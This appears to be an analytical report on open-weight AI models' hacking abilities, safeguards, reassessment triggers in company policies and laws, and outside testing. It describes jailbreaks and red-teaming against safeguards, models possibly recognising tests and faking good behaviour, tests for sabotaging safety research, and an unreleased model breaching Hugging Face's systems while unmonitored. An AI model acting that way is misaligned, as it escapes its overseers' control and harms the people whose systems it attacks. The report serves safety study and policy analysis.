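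The argument depends on falling training costs, which Pilz, Heim and Brown had analysed in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). As computing gets cheaper and training methods improve, reaching a given level of ability costs less. As an invented example, suppose that the first model with some ability costs $100 million to train and that the cost falls by two thirds each year. A similar model would cost about $11 million after two years and $1.2 million after four. More organisations can afford to train one each year, and the ability becomes openly available if any of them publishes the weights. The same trend lets the richest developers stay ahead, so they will usually discover a dangerous ability first and can warn everyone else.

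On this view, safeguards on the leading models are worth having even if they eventually become irrelevant. But a developer that hides what its model can do wastes part of the buffer, because defenders cannot prepare for an ability they do not know about.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides adaptation into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. A hospital preparing for AI-assisted hacking, for example, might replace software that no longer receives updates, watch its network for intruders, and keep backups of its records.

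Software makers also have to deliver security fixes faster. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes some fixes before it sends them to users. Such a delay was a tolerable risk when few people could exploit it in time. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports experiments by the research organisation Epoch AI with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). The model turned fixes published this way into working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, using about $1,000 of computing.

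### How many months open models lag behind

The length of the buffer depends partly on how far open models are behind closed ones. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months, using other organisations' data on general ability. Later estimates have varied with the models and tests used.

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index since January, up from three months in the previous estimate. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. It later judged that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, matched a closed model from December 2025 in general ability and one from February 2026 in hacking, which put it six months behind overall but four months behind at hacking.

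AISI's July analysis covered only hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this second result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests, and a model may stall there because it plans badly over a long attack, even if it has the hacking skills. AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a slightly longer lag for GLM-5.3, the August successor to GLM-5.2.

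| Source | Open model | Ability tested | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | Leading open models | General | 4 to 8 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 evaluation | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Leading open models | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
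| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

A lag in months can be converted into a difference in ability. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every d months, and open models are L months behind, then

ratio of task lengths = 2^(L/d)

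With AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the best closed model could complete tasks 1.8 times as long as open models could if the lag is four months, and 3.3 times as long if it is eight. If the best closed model could complete eight-hour hacking tasks, open models would manage tasks of about two and a half to four and a half hours. With the older doubling time of eight months, the ratio would be only 1.4 to 2. Faster progress makes open models look further behind, but defenders still have only four to eight months before open models reach the best closed model's current level.

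Few institutions can prepare that quickly. Federally funded American researchers, for example, have almost a year before the November 2026 policy on DNA screening takes full effect. The lag may be longer or shorter in biology than in hacking, but a government that starts writing a rule when a dangerous ability first appears will probably finish after an open model has it.

### Kimi K3 and its successor

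On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 through its own service and announced that the weights would follow by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model together and published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

On ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

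On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, whereas the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is the better guide. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps on the same test, which would put Kimi K3 about five months behind.

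The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks. The institutes called the assessment preliminary, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later published the weights.

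Such a result would have been the best in the world five months earlier, but by July it was "significantly below" the frontier. The assessment, which a reader could easily have found reassuring, soon went out of date. In October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Kimi's announcement describes as Kimi K3 with much more training added at the end. The weights were due by 4 November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the new model matched Anthropic's restricted June model on three new ranges with stronger defences than The Last Ones.

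AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro finished three of ten attempts at one test and Mythos 5 finished two, too few to establish which is better. Neither model completed Zero Energy, which OpenAI's newest models had solved on every completed run. AISI concludes that open models' lag has "broadly held" since July, while the ability available to everyone has increased. In July, AISI could not say whether open models would match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. They have since matched it, almost as quickly as they matched earlier, smaller advances.

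Anyone may download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but few people have a computer that can run it. Moonshot describes it as a "3T-class" model, meaning it has roughly three trillion parameters. Storing them would take about 1.5 terabytes of memory even at four bits each. Most users will have to rent computers or use a hosted version. The companies providing either could monitor for misuse, although an attacker can look for one that doesn't.

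### Countermeasures that survive release

A developer has to build any lasting protection into the model before publishing the weights, or else publish them later or not at all. AISI says that no current approach guarantees safety but that several together could meaningfully reduce the risk.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has produced some of the best results, because a model that never learned something has no hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had removed material related to biological threats. The models did not noticeably lose other abilities, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such material, more than ten times as much as earlier methods could withstand. However, a filtered model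 could still use dangerous information it was given, for instance through a search tool. Kimi K3.1 Pro is also more than 400 times the size of these models, and a larger model may be better at working out what the filter removed.

Results for specialised biology models are less encouraging. In October 2026, AISI assessed filtering in open-weight models that work with proteins and found it "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning" (further training on a smaller set of examples). Filtering probably works even less well against hacking than against biological misuse. A developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good general assistant, but much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming, which customers want the model to be good at.

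Other researchers try to train an existing model to resist tampering, so that later training does not restore a harmful ability. Tamirisa and colleagues reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that their method could withstand hundreds of steps of such training. Qi, Wei and colleagues then retested leading methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (presented in 2025) and found that small changes to the test could defeat protection that had looked durable. Because developers cannot repair an open-weight model's safeguards after release, as they can a closed model's, the test has to be right beforehand.

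Staged release gives some of that time back. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Vetted security partners tested the model in the meantime. In a news story that month, Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. They quote the view that Chinese developers' handling of open-weight risk was becoming more sophisticated.

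But two weeks is short for an independent test. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after the model came out, and published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, after the weights were already public. The joint Kimi K3 assessment shows that a quicker test is possible, but it was narrower. A delay also protects the public only if the developer can extend it after a bad result, and Moonshot published the Kimi K3 weights even though the safeguards had not prevented attempts at hacking.

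Developers can also test a model after altering it as an attacker would. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues trained a version to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that this version still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level, though the altered version might have slightly increased the biological ability available from open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

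This is much better evidence than a test of the model as the developer ships it, because refusals no longer hide what the model can do. But it still depends on the testers being at least as skilled and well funded as later users. For example, Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by further training Kimi K3, whose weights were already public. Another organisation with enough computing power could have attempted the same, and a July test of the original Kimi K3 could not have measured the result. AISI acknowledges that its July analysis probably underestimates open models slightly, because it did not try to optimise their performance.

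Some developers use few of the safeguards available to them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation that found GLM-5.2 a few months behind the leading closed models in ability and far behind in safety. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, even without a jailbreak.

### The dispute over open release

Supporters of open models object that this discussion treats publication mainly as a loss of control, when many users benefit from the developer's lack of control. A hospital or bank can run an open model on its own computers without sending confidential data to anyone, adapt it to its own work, and rely on it staying the same. Researchers also need the weights for some safety research, including some of AISI's.

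Competition also lowers prices. AISI compared pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. It paid $15.17 a task for Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. For Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures were $12.50 and $0.28. With $1,000, a security team or an attacker could run 80 such tasks on Opus 4.5 or more than 3,500 on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Defenders want open models partly because closed models block some of their legitimate work. They also can't lose access to a model they have downloaded, whereas even approved users of Mythos 5 lost access in June 2026. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that defenders can use an open model on material that must stay inside the company,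 such as logs and reports of unpatched flaws, but then have to manage access and monitoring themselves.

Some defenders already rely on open models. The security company Graphistry said GLM-5.2 was the first open model it would recommend for work close to the frontier, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used open-weight models in July while fending off an attack by OpenAI's AI agents.

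The security objection is that attackers gain the same privacy and independence. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argues that most cybercrime is not held back by any one task, but that private AI agents could help criminals with many tasks at once.

Anthropic makes a similar case against GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In simulated tests, simple attacks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues conclude that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived", about five months after Mythos Preview was announced, and that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, because it competes with Z.ai and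 has accused it of copying Claude. Barry's estimate of a six- to seven-month lag would also place GLM-5.3 slightly below Mythos Preview in overall hacking ability, though it may be closer at writing exploits. Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can benefit from the model too.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, suggested in early autumn that the warnings had been exaggerated. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, with more incidents but no sudden collapse. A wave of serious software flaws then became public in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it and that "fine" may have been the wrong word. He notes that finding a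 flaw is only one step in an attack. For example, in the Firefox experiments, an attacker would still have had to get people to visit a malicious website.

His argument usefully counters predictions of immediate disaster, but a month or two is too short a test. Criminals need time to build tools around a new model, and agencies need time to notice. In its late November warning, the NCSC named both cheap open models and illegally resold access as sources of the attackers' AI, but didn't say how much either contributed. If most of the attacks used resold access, stricter rules on open release would have prevented few of them, and better account checks by closed developers would have prevented more.

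## When an assessment must be redone

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to get its assessment right the first time, while one that sells access can test again but has to decide when. It can fix the triggers in advance, such as a number of months, an amount of extra training or the release of a new model. Or it can keep a running estimate of the risk and act when the estimate approaches a limit. Companies and legislators have mostly chosen fixed triggers, which outsiders can check more easily. A running estimate can allow a faster response but depends on more guesswork.

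### Triggers in company policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July, calls for new assessments both on a schedule and after certain events. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has assessed. If it decides that a model used only internally poses significantly greater risks from automated research or from misalignment (pursuing goals its developer did not intend), it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Greater usefulness to criminals does not trigger this deadline, which is reasonable as long as nobody outside the company can use the model.

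OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or changed product that could plausibly reach a danger threshold not addressed by OpenAI's existing safeguards. This includes every leading model OpenAI plans to release and changes to older models, such as letting customers train them further or publishing their weights. The framework sets no interval in months for repeating assessments. OpenAI runs automated tests first, then an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the scores and can ask for slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies. OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use it.

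The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* relies on alert levels. The company regularly tests its leading models and sets each alert to go off before a model reaches a "critical capability level", its term for a danger threshold. An alert leads to a closer assessment. Before releasing a model that has reached a critical level, the company reviews a safety case for it.

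Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists a competitor's release as a reason to redo an assessment, although a rival model that is easier to jailbreak can quickly make an assessment out of date. OpenAI does consider other companies' models when it judges whether its own safeguards are sufficient. It may lower its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, but it would have to announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor.

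### Triggers in law

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that company frameworks became a foundation for regulation, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must update their report on each of their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. They must update it sooner if they have reason to think their case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for example because of new tools or further training. They must also review their whole framework at least once a year.

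SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks every year and to publish any important change within 30 days. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires an annual review. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

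| Policy or law | What prompts a new assessment or review | What the developer must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Three to six months passing; release of a significantly more capable model; a riskier internal model | Publish its analysis; keep specified protections if a model reaches a biological or chemical threshold |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A release or major change that could reach a new threshold | At "High", have safeguards before release; at "Critical", have them during development too |
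| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Regular tests that reach an alert level | Assess the model more closely; review a safety case before release if it has reached a critical level |
| EU Code of Practice | Six months passing, for the most capable models; evidence that undermines the old assessment | Send an updated report to the EU's AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | A new or substantially modified model; a year passing, for the framework | Publish a report on the model; publish important changes to the framework |
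| New York, RAISE Act | A year passing, for the framework | Revise the framework if necessary |
| Illinois, SB 315 | A year passing, from 2028 | Undergo an independent audit |

The annual reviews in the American laws apply to a company's rules, so they do not mean that a model can go untested for a year. Companies may also have to assess one model against several sets of rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, is a separate document with its own risk tiers for hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four risks that the EU Code names.

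### Why companies changed their first triggers

Early policies tied testing to "effective compute", the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Anthropic used a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, aimed for a sixfold one. To illustrate another point in its current policy, Anthropic supposes that effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a developer would reach these three thresholds after about four, eight and ten months.

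Compute was a convenient trigger because a developer knows how much it has used. But by April 2025, OpenAI had found that advances in reasoning could produce new capabilities with less extra training than before. A compute trigger would miss these gains, as well as gains from letting a model work longer or giving it better agent software.

Anthropic also had a calendar trigger, which it found too demanding. Its first policy required new tests after every three months of improvements to a model, and in October 2024 the company extended this to six months (Anthropic, 2026). Its latest tests had finished three days late, and it said the extra time had made them better. Frequent deadlines had also left its teams less time to develop better methods. This is a fair reason for the extension, since a rushed test can miss what a model can do, but each result has to remain valid for twice as long.

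The policy had originally included a safety margin to cover the time between tests. Anthropic aimed to issue a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from a threshold. Because it tested at every fourfold increase, a model that had just passed one test would still be below the threshold at the next, by a factor of 1.5 (six divided by four).

Anthropic could not establish the margin in practice. It admitted in 2024 that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish it, and that no technique available then could confidently predict how much more compute a model would need to reach a threshold. It replaced the sixfold figure with a requirement for informal estimates of future progress. The EU Code also requires a safety margin, which must allow for later gains in capability and for tests that underestimate a model, but it gives no number.

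### How much can change between tests

AISI's doubling times for hacking offer another way to judge these intervals. The table shows how much the length of tasks the best models can complete would grow between assessments, at AISI's November 2025 and February 2026 estimates and at a faster, hypothetical rate. It includes a row for seven months because, under Anthropic's policy, a Risk Report may describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication. The information in a report could therefore be seven months old just before the next one comes out.

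| Time since the assessment | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 4 times |
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 5 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.9 times | 16 times |

A developer can use the same growth rates to set a safety margin. Suppose it tests every six months and considers a model dangerous if the model can complete eight-hour hacking tasks. If task length doubles every eight months, it grows about 1.7-fold between tests, so the alarm threshold should be about 4.8 hours. A model just below that threshold would reach eight hours at the next test. But if task length actually doubles every 4.7 months, the model would reach eight hours after about three and a half months, and the developer wouldn't find out until the next test two and a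 half months later. Allowing for the faster rate would lower the threshold to about 3.3 hours, or about 1.4 hours with annual tests.

These figures describe progress from one leading model to the next, so they overstate how much a single model changes after release. Testing every new model before release lets a developer notice the next big advance without scheduled reassessments. The developer still needs a schedule or some other trigger to catch gradual changes, such as better agent software and small updates.

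A six-month interval therefore looks defensible for a company's released models if the company also tests before each major release, as in Anthropic's policy. A yearly review of the rules themselves is harder to defend, because by the end of the year the models could be completing tasks six times as long as those the company had in mind when it last chose its tests and thresholds. Progress can also come in jumps that an average growth rate does not account for, as it did with Mythos Preview.

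Companies have revised their rules more often than once a year. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and amended it four times by July. One amendment changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, and two changed the threshold for automated research. Frequent amendments keep a policy up to date but make successive assessments harder to compare, because a model may fall below a new threshold even though it would have reached the old one.

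### What happens at a threshold

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach the next danger level before adequate protections were ready. As late as May 2025, the policy (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

The February 2026 rewrite removed that general commitment. For models that reach CB-1 (help with known biological or chemical weapons), Anthropic now promises to maintain protections at least as strong as those it activated for Claude Opus 4. For CB-2 (help with new ones), it promises to apply such protections to more kinds of request. It separately recommends stricter standards for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

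Anthropic's reason is that total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument, especially when attackers can switch models. But any company could use it to justify continuing after a bad result, and a new assessment is less useful if the developer will release the model regardless of the result. Anthropic has kept a narrower promise to delay highly capable models in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead over its competitors. It defines "highly capable" by a model's ability to automate AI research, so a model's usefulness to criminals would not trigger this promise.

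None of the policy's four thresholds is specifically about hacking, but OpenAI's framework has two hacking thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In April 2025 OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical threshold. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company had not yet specified its responses to the Critical thresholds. Until it did, the rule for a model that reached one was to halt further development.

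Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, tested that rule in August 2026. After a few days of evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for models intended for release. OpenAI had also put its largest planned training run on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

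The trigger worked in that it quickly changed what the company did, but OpenAI had to work out much of its response afterward. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in mid-August, and that most of it dated from 2023. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security. Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on whether the security requirements it wrote that month count as the safeguards it had not yet specified.

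The pause also happened because another of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring system had not been running on that model because the company had underestimated what it could do. Any precaution that starts only above a certain level of ability has this weakness, because it will not start if the developer underestimates the model.

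### A running estimate of the risk

Clymer and colleagues' safety case for misuse safeguards, by contrast, is an argument that a hypothetical developer maintains for as long as its model is on sale. It begins with a red-team test.

Experts on a particular crime write a set of requests that represent the help someone would need to commit it. Red-teamers then try to get the protected model to answer these requests. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer) and records how long it took to get. The grades and times produce a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests they had fulfilled after a given time.

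Account bans would keep interrupting this test, so the developer turns them off. Instead, it tells red-teamers when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty. To set the penalty, a separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open another account. The developer then combines the individual curves into an estimate for attackers in general.

An uplift model then converts this estimate into expected harm. Experts supply most of its other inputs, such as how many people will try and how long they will persist, and capability evaluations show how much the unprotected model would improve their chances. Clymer and colleagues write the delay that the safeguards add as

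p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests someone needs answered, Q is how many they would make in a day with an unprotected model, and E(r) is the number of days they spend getting past the safeguards. The right-hand side is their chance of success with the unprotected model after r/Q days. With the protected model, they need E(r) more days to reach the same chance.

The developer also sets a threshold, the maximum expected harm it will allow the model to add in a year, and releases the model only if the estimate is below it. After release, the red team keeps looking for weaknesses and searches the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, as an attacker would. Each discovery changes the estimate. If the estimate rises toward the threshold, the developer has to repair the safeguards or restrict access before the estimate reaches it.

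This approach also has a safety margin, based on reaction time. It assumes that every safeguard could fail today and asks how high the risk would rise before the developer could respond. In the paper's example, the response takes a month, so the risk has to stay below the threshold for a month after a complete failure. The developer doesn't have to predict when the next model will become dangerous, as it does with Anthropic's sixfold margin, but it does need to know how quickly it can repair a safeguard. The paper recommends practising this in drills before release.

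### An example with a deadline

Suppose 100 people a year attempt a certain crime, and each success does $100 million of damage. The red team finds that getting past the safeguards takes as long as the useful work, so someone who spends 60 days gets 30 days' worth of help. All these numbers are invented.

| Time people are willing to spend | People a year | Chance of success with safeguards | Chance of success after a universal jailbreak |
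|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 60 days | 30 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 120 days | 10 | 1% | 5% |

With safeguards, the expected number of successes is 30 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.13 a year, or $13 million of damage. Without any AI model, only the ten most patient would have a chance of success, 0.5% each, and the expected damage would be $5 million. The protected model therefore adds $8 million a year, which is below the developer's threshold of $20 million, so the developer releases it.

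Then somebody publishes a universal jailbreak that removes the whole delay. The expected number of successes would eventually rise to 0.86 a year, or $86 million of damage, and the model would be adding $81 million. The risk does not rise to that level at once, because people still need time to finish their projects. Suppose it climbs steadily over 120 days. It would pass the threshold after

120 × (20 − 8) ÷ (81 − 8) = about 20 days

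The developer therefore has 20 days from publication to repair the safeguards or restrict access. If its red team takes six days to notice the jailbreak, the developer has 14 days left.

A developer that had promised to respond within a month would be too late, because by day 30 the model would be adding about $26 million a year. The developer could have found this out before release by simulating the jailbreak, and would then have had to prepare a faster response or strengthen other defences that do not depend on the safeguards. Scheduled reviews would be little help, because the jailbreak might appear the day after a six-monthly review.

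### Where the estimate can go wrong

Several numbers in such a model are guesses. In the example, if 35 people a year rather than ten were willing to spend 120 days, the protected model would add about $20.5 million and exceed the threshold without any jailbreak. No red team can discover how many such people exist. Clymer and colleagues reply that an uncertain model is generally better than none. They suggest choosing cautious values but warn that too much caution leads to false alarms and burdens developers unnecessarily.

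A red team may also behave differently from real attackers. To avoid underestimating attackers, the paper recommends hiring red-teamers with proven skill, giving them at least the resources an attacker would have, and letting them start with the easiest requests. It also recommends paying bonuses for success and replacing people who perform much worse than the others. Red-teamers should not own shares in the developer, since they might then benefit from finding nothing.

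A red team cannot break the law, but real attackers have used stolen accounts, and an operator banned by Anthropic was back within days. In the paper, experts adjust the estimate to account for illegal methods, which adds another guess. The attackers in the paper are also novices who have less than $30,000 and work for more than two weeks. A safety case for hacking would have to cover espionage groups and intruders who finish within hours.

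Automation could make continuous testing cheaper and more thorough. Anthropic aimed to build a system that found jailbreaks in its biological and chemical classifiers at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic reached this goal in October 2026, after Anthropic itself compared the system with bounties that had run from April to September. Anthropic had also noted that it might in future face attackers more sophisticated than its existing methods could simulate.

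Safeguards may also fail together. Suppose a model has three layers of protection and each stops nine attacks in ten. If the layers failed independently, one attack in 1,000 would get through. But if half of the attacks that beat the first layer also beat the other two, one in 20 would get through, 50 times as many. Testing the layers together, as the main red-team exercise does for everything except bans, avoids most of the error that comes from assuming they fail independently.

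Several attackers can also succeed at once if they share a jailbreak. In the example, an average of 0.13 successes a year could mean isolated crimes or a 1.3% chance each year that ten people succeed at once. The expected harm is the same, but the second case could bring a billion dollars of harm in a single year. A threshold based on the average doesn't distinguish the two cases, so a developer worried about rare disasters needs a separate limit on the worst plausible outcome. The paper's simulated jailbreak partly addresses this by testing whether the developer could react in time.

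A safety case can go out of date. The 2025 paper had to argue that models behave the same in tests as in normal use, and it relied partly on the judgement that language models could not yet fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) listed as a limitation of its misalignment assessment that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed. Anyone reusing the 2025 paper's argument would need new evidence that test behaviour matches normal behaviour.

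The developer also makes most of the important judgements, a problem that paying red-teamers properly does not solve. In the paper's outline of a safety case, seven of the supporting points depend on expert assessment, and the developer chooses the experts. It also chooses the threshold, which determines the deadline. If the developer in the example had set the threshold at $30 million, it would have had 36 days for the repair instead of 20.

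Companies still make similar choices when the triggers are fixed. Anthropic decides whether a new model is "significantly more capable", and its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether a Risk Report is adequate. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can reject them, subject to oversight by a board committee.

Anthropic's latest delay depends on the same kind of judgement. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that the company wanted to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Amodei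 said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic has set a date for the next decision, but it will judge for itself whether its progress is good enough.

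## Outside testers and the limits on their pace

Anthropic will judge its own progress in January. Outside testers can check such judgements, but most depend on developers for access. The nonprofit METR has tested leading models since March 2023, and government institutes and specialist companies now do so too. In 2026, models improved faster than testers could build new tests.

### Who tests, and on what terms

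AISI and CAISI test models for the British and American governments. METR studies what AI agents can do on their own, and SecureBio specialises in biology. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Companies such as Irregular and EquiStamp also build and run tests.

Developers usually give testers a model shortly before its release. OpenAI says outside teams have tested early versions of its models since GPT-4. The company told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of o3 received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) as well as the final release candidates.

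Testers often get more access than customers do. AISI can switch off a developer's classifiers, and some developers let testers read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. When Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at AISI tested whether four models would sabotage safety research, they could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5.

Nobody needs permission to test an open-weight model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists several assessments of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen that had no company involvement. Working independently gives testers more freedom to publish, but by the time they test the model, its weights are already public and nobody can recall it.

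For closed models, the right to publish depends on an agreement with the developer. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study of AI agents used inside the companies. The companies had to approve the disclosure of non-public facts. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

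### Less time and more expensive tests

Some testers now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published soon after the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. They often share a single connection with other testers, and the developer limits their use of it.

Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that Apollo had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and could read its reasoning on only two of them. On AISI's Zero Energy range, the same model's median run took 42.6 hours, so a tester with three days could not complete two such runs one after the other. A larger sample would require many runs at once, which is difficult on a capped connection.

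Small samples give imprecise estimates. By the usual formula, a tester needs about 93 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of telling a 30% success rate from a 50% one. At $429 a run, the median cost for GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, those attempts would cost roughly $40,000 per model.

Tests also become too easy. In October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon nearly saturated Apollo's tests of whether a model could sabotage AI research, and did better than the human baselines. This made Apollo less confident about the limits of the model's abilities. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that very high scores could also mean that companies are training on the tests. In that case the models would be less capable than their scores suggest.

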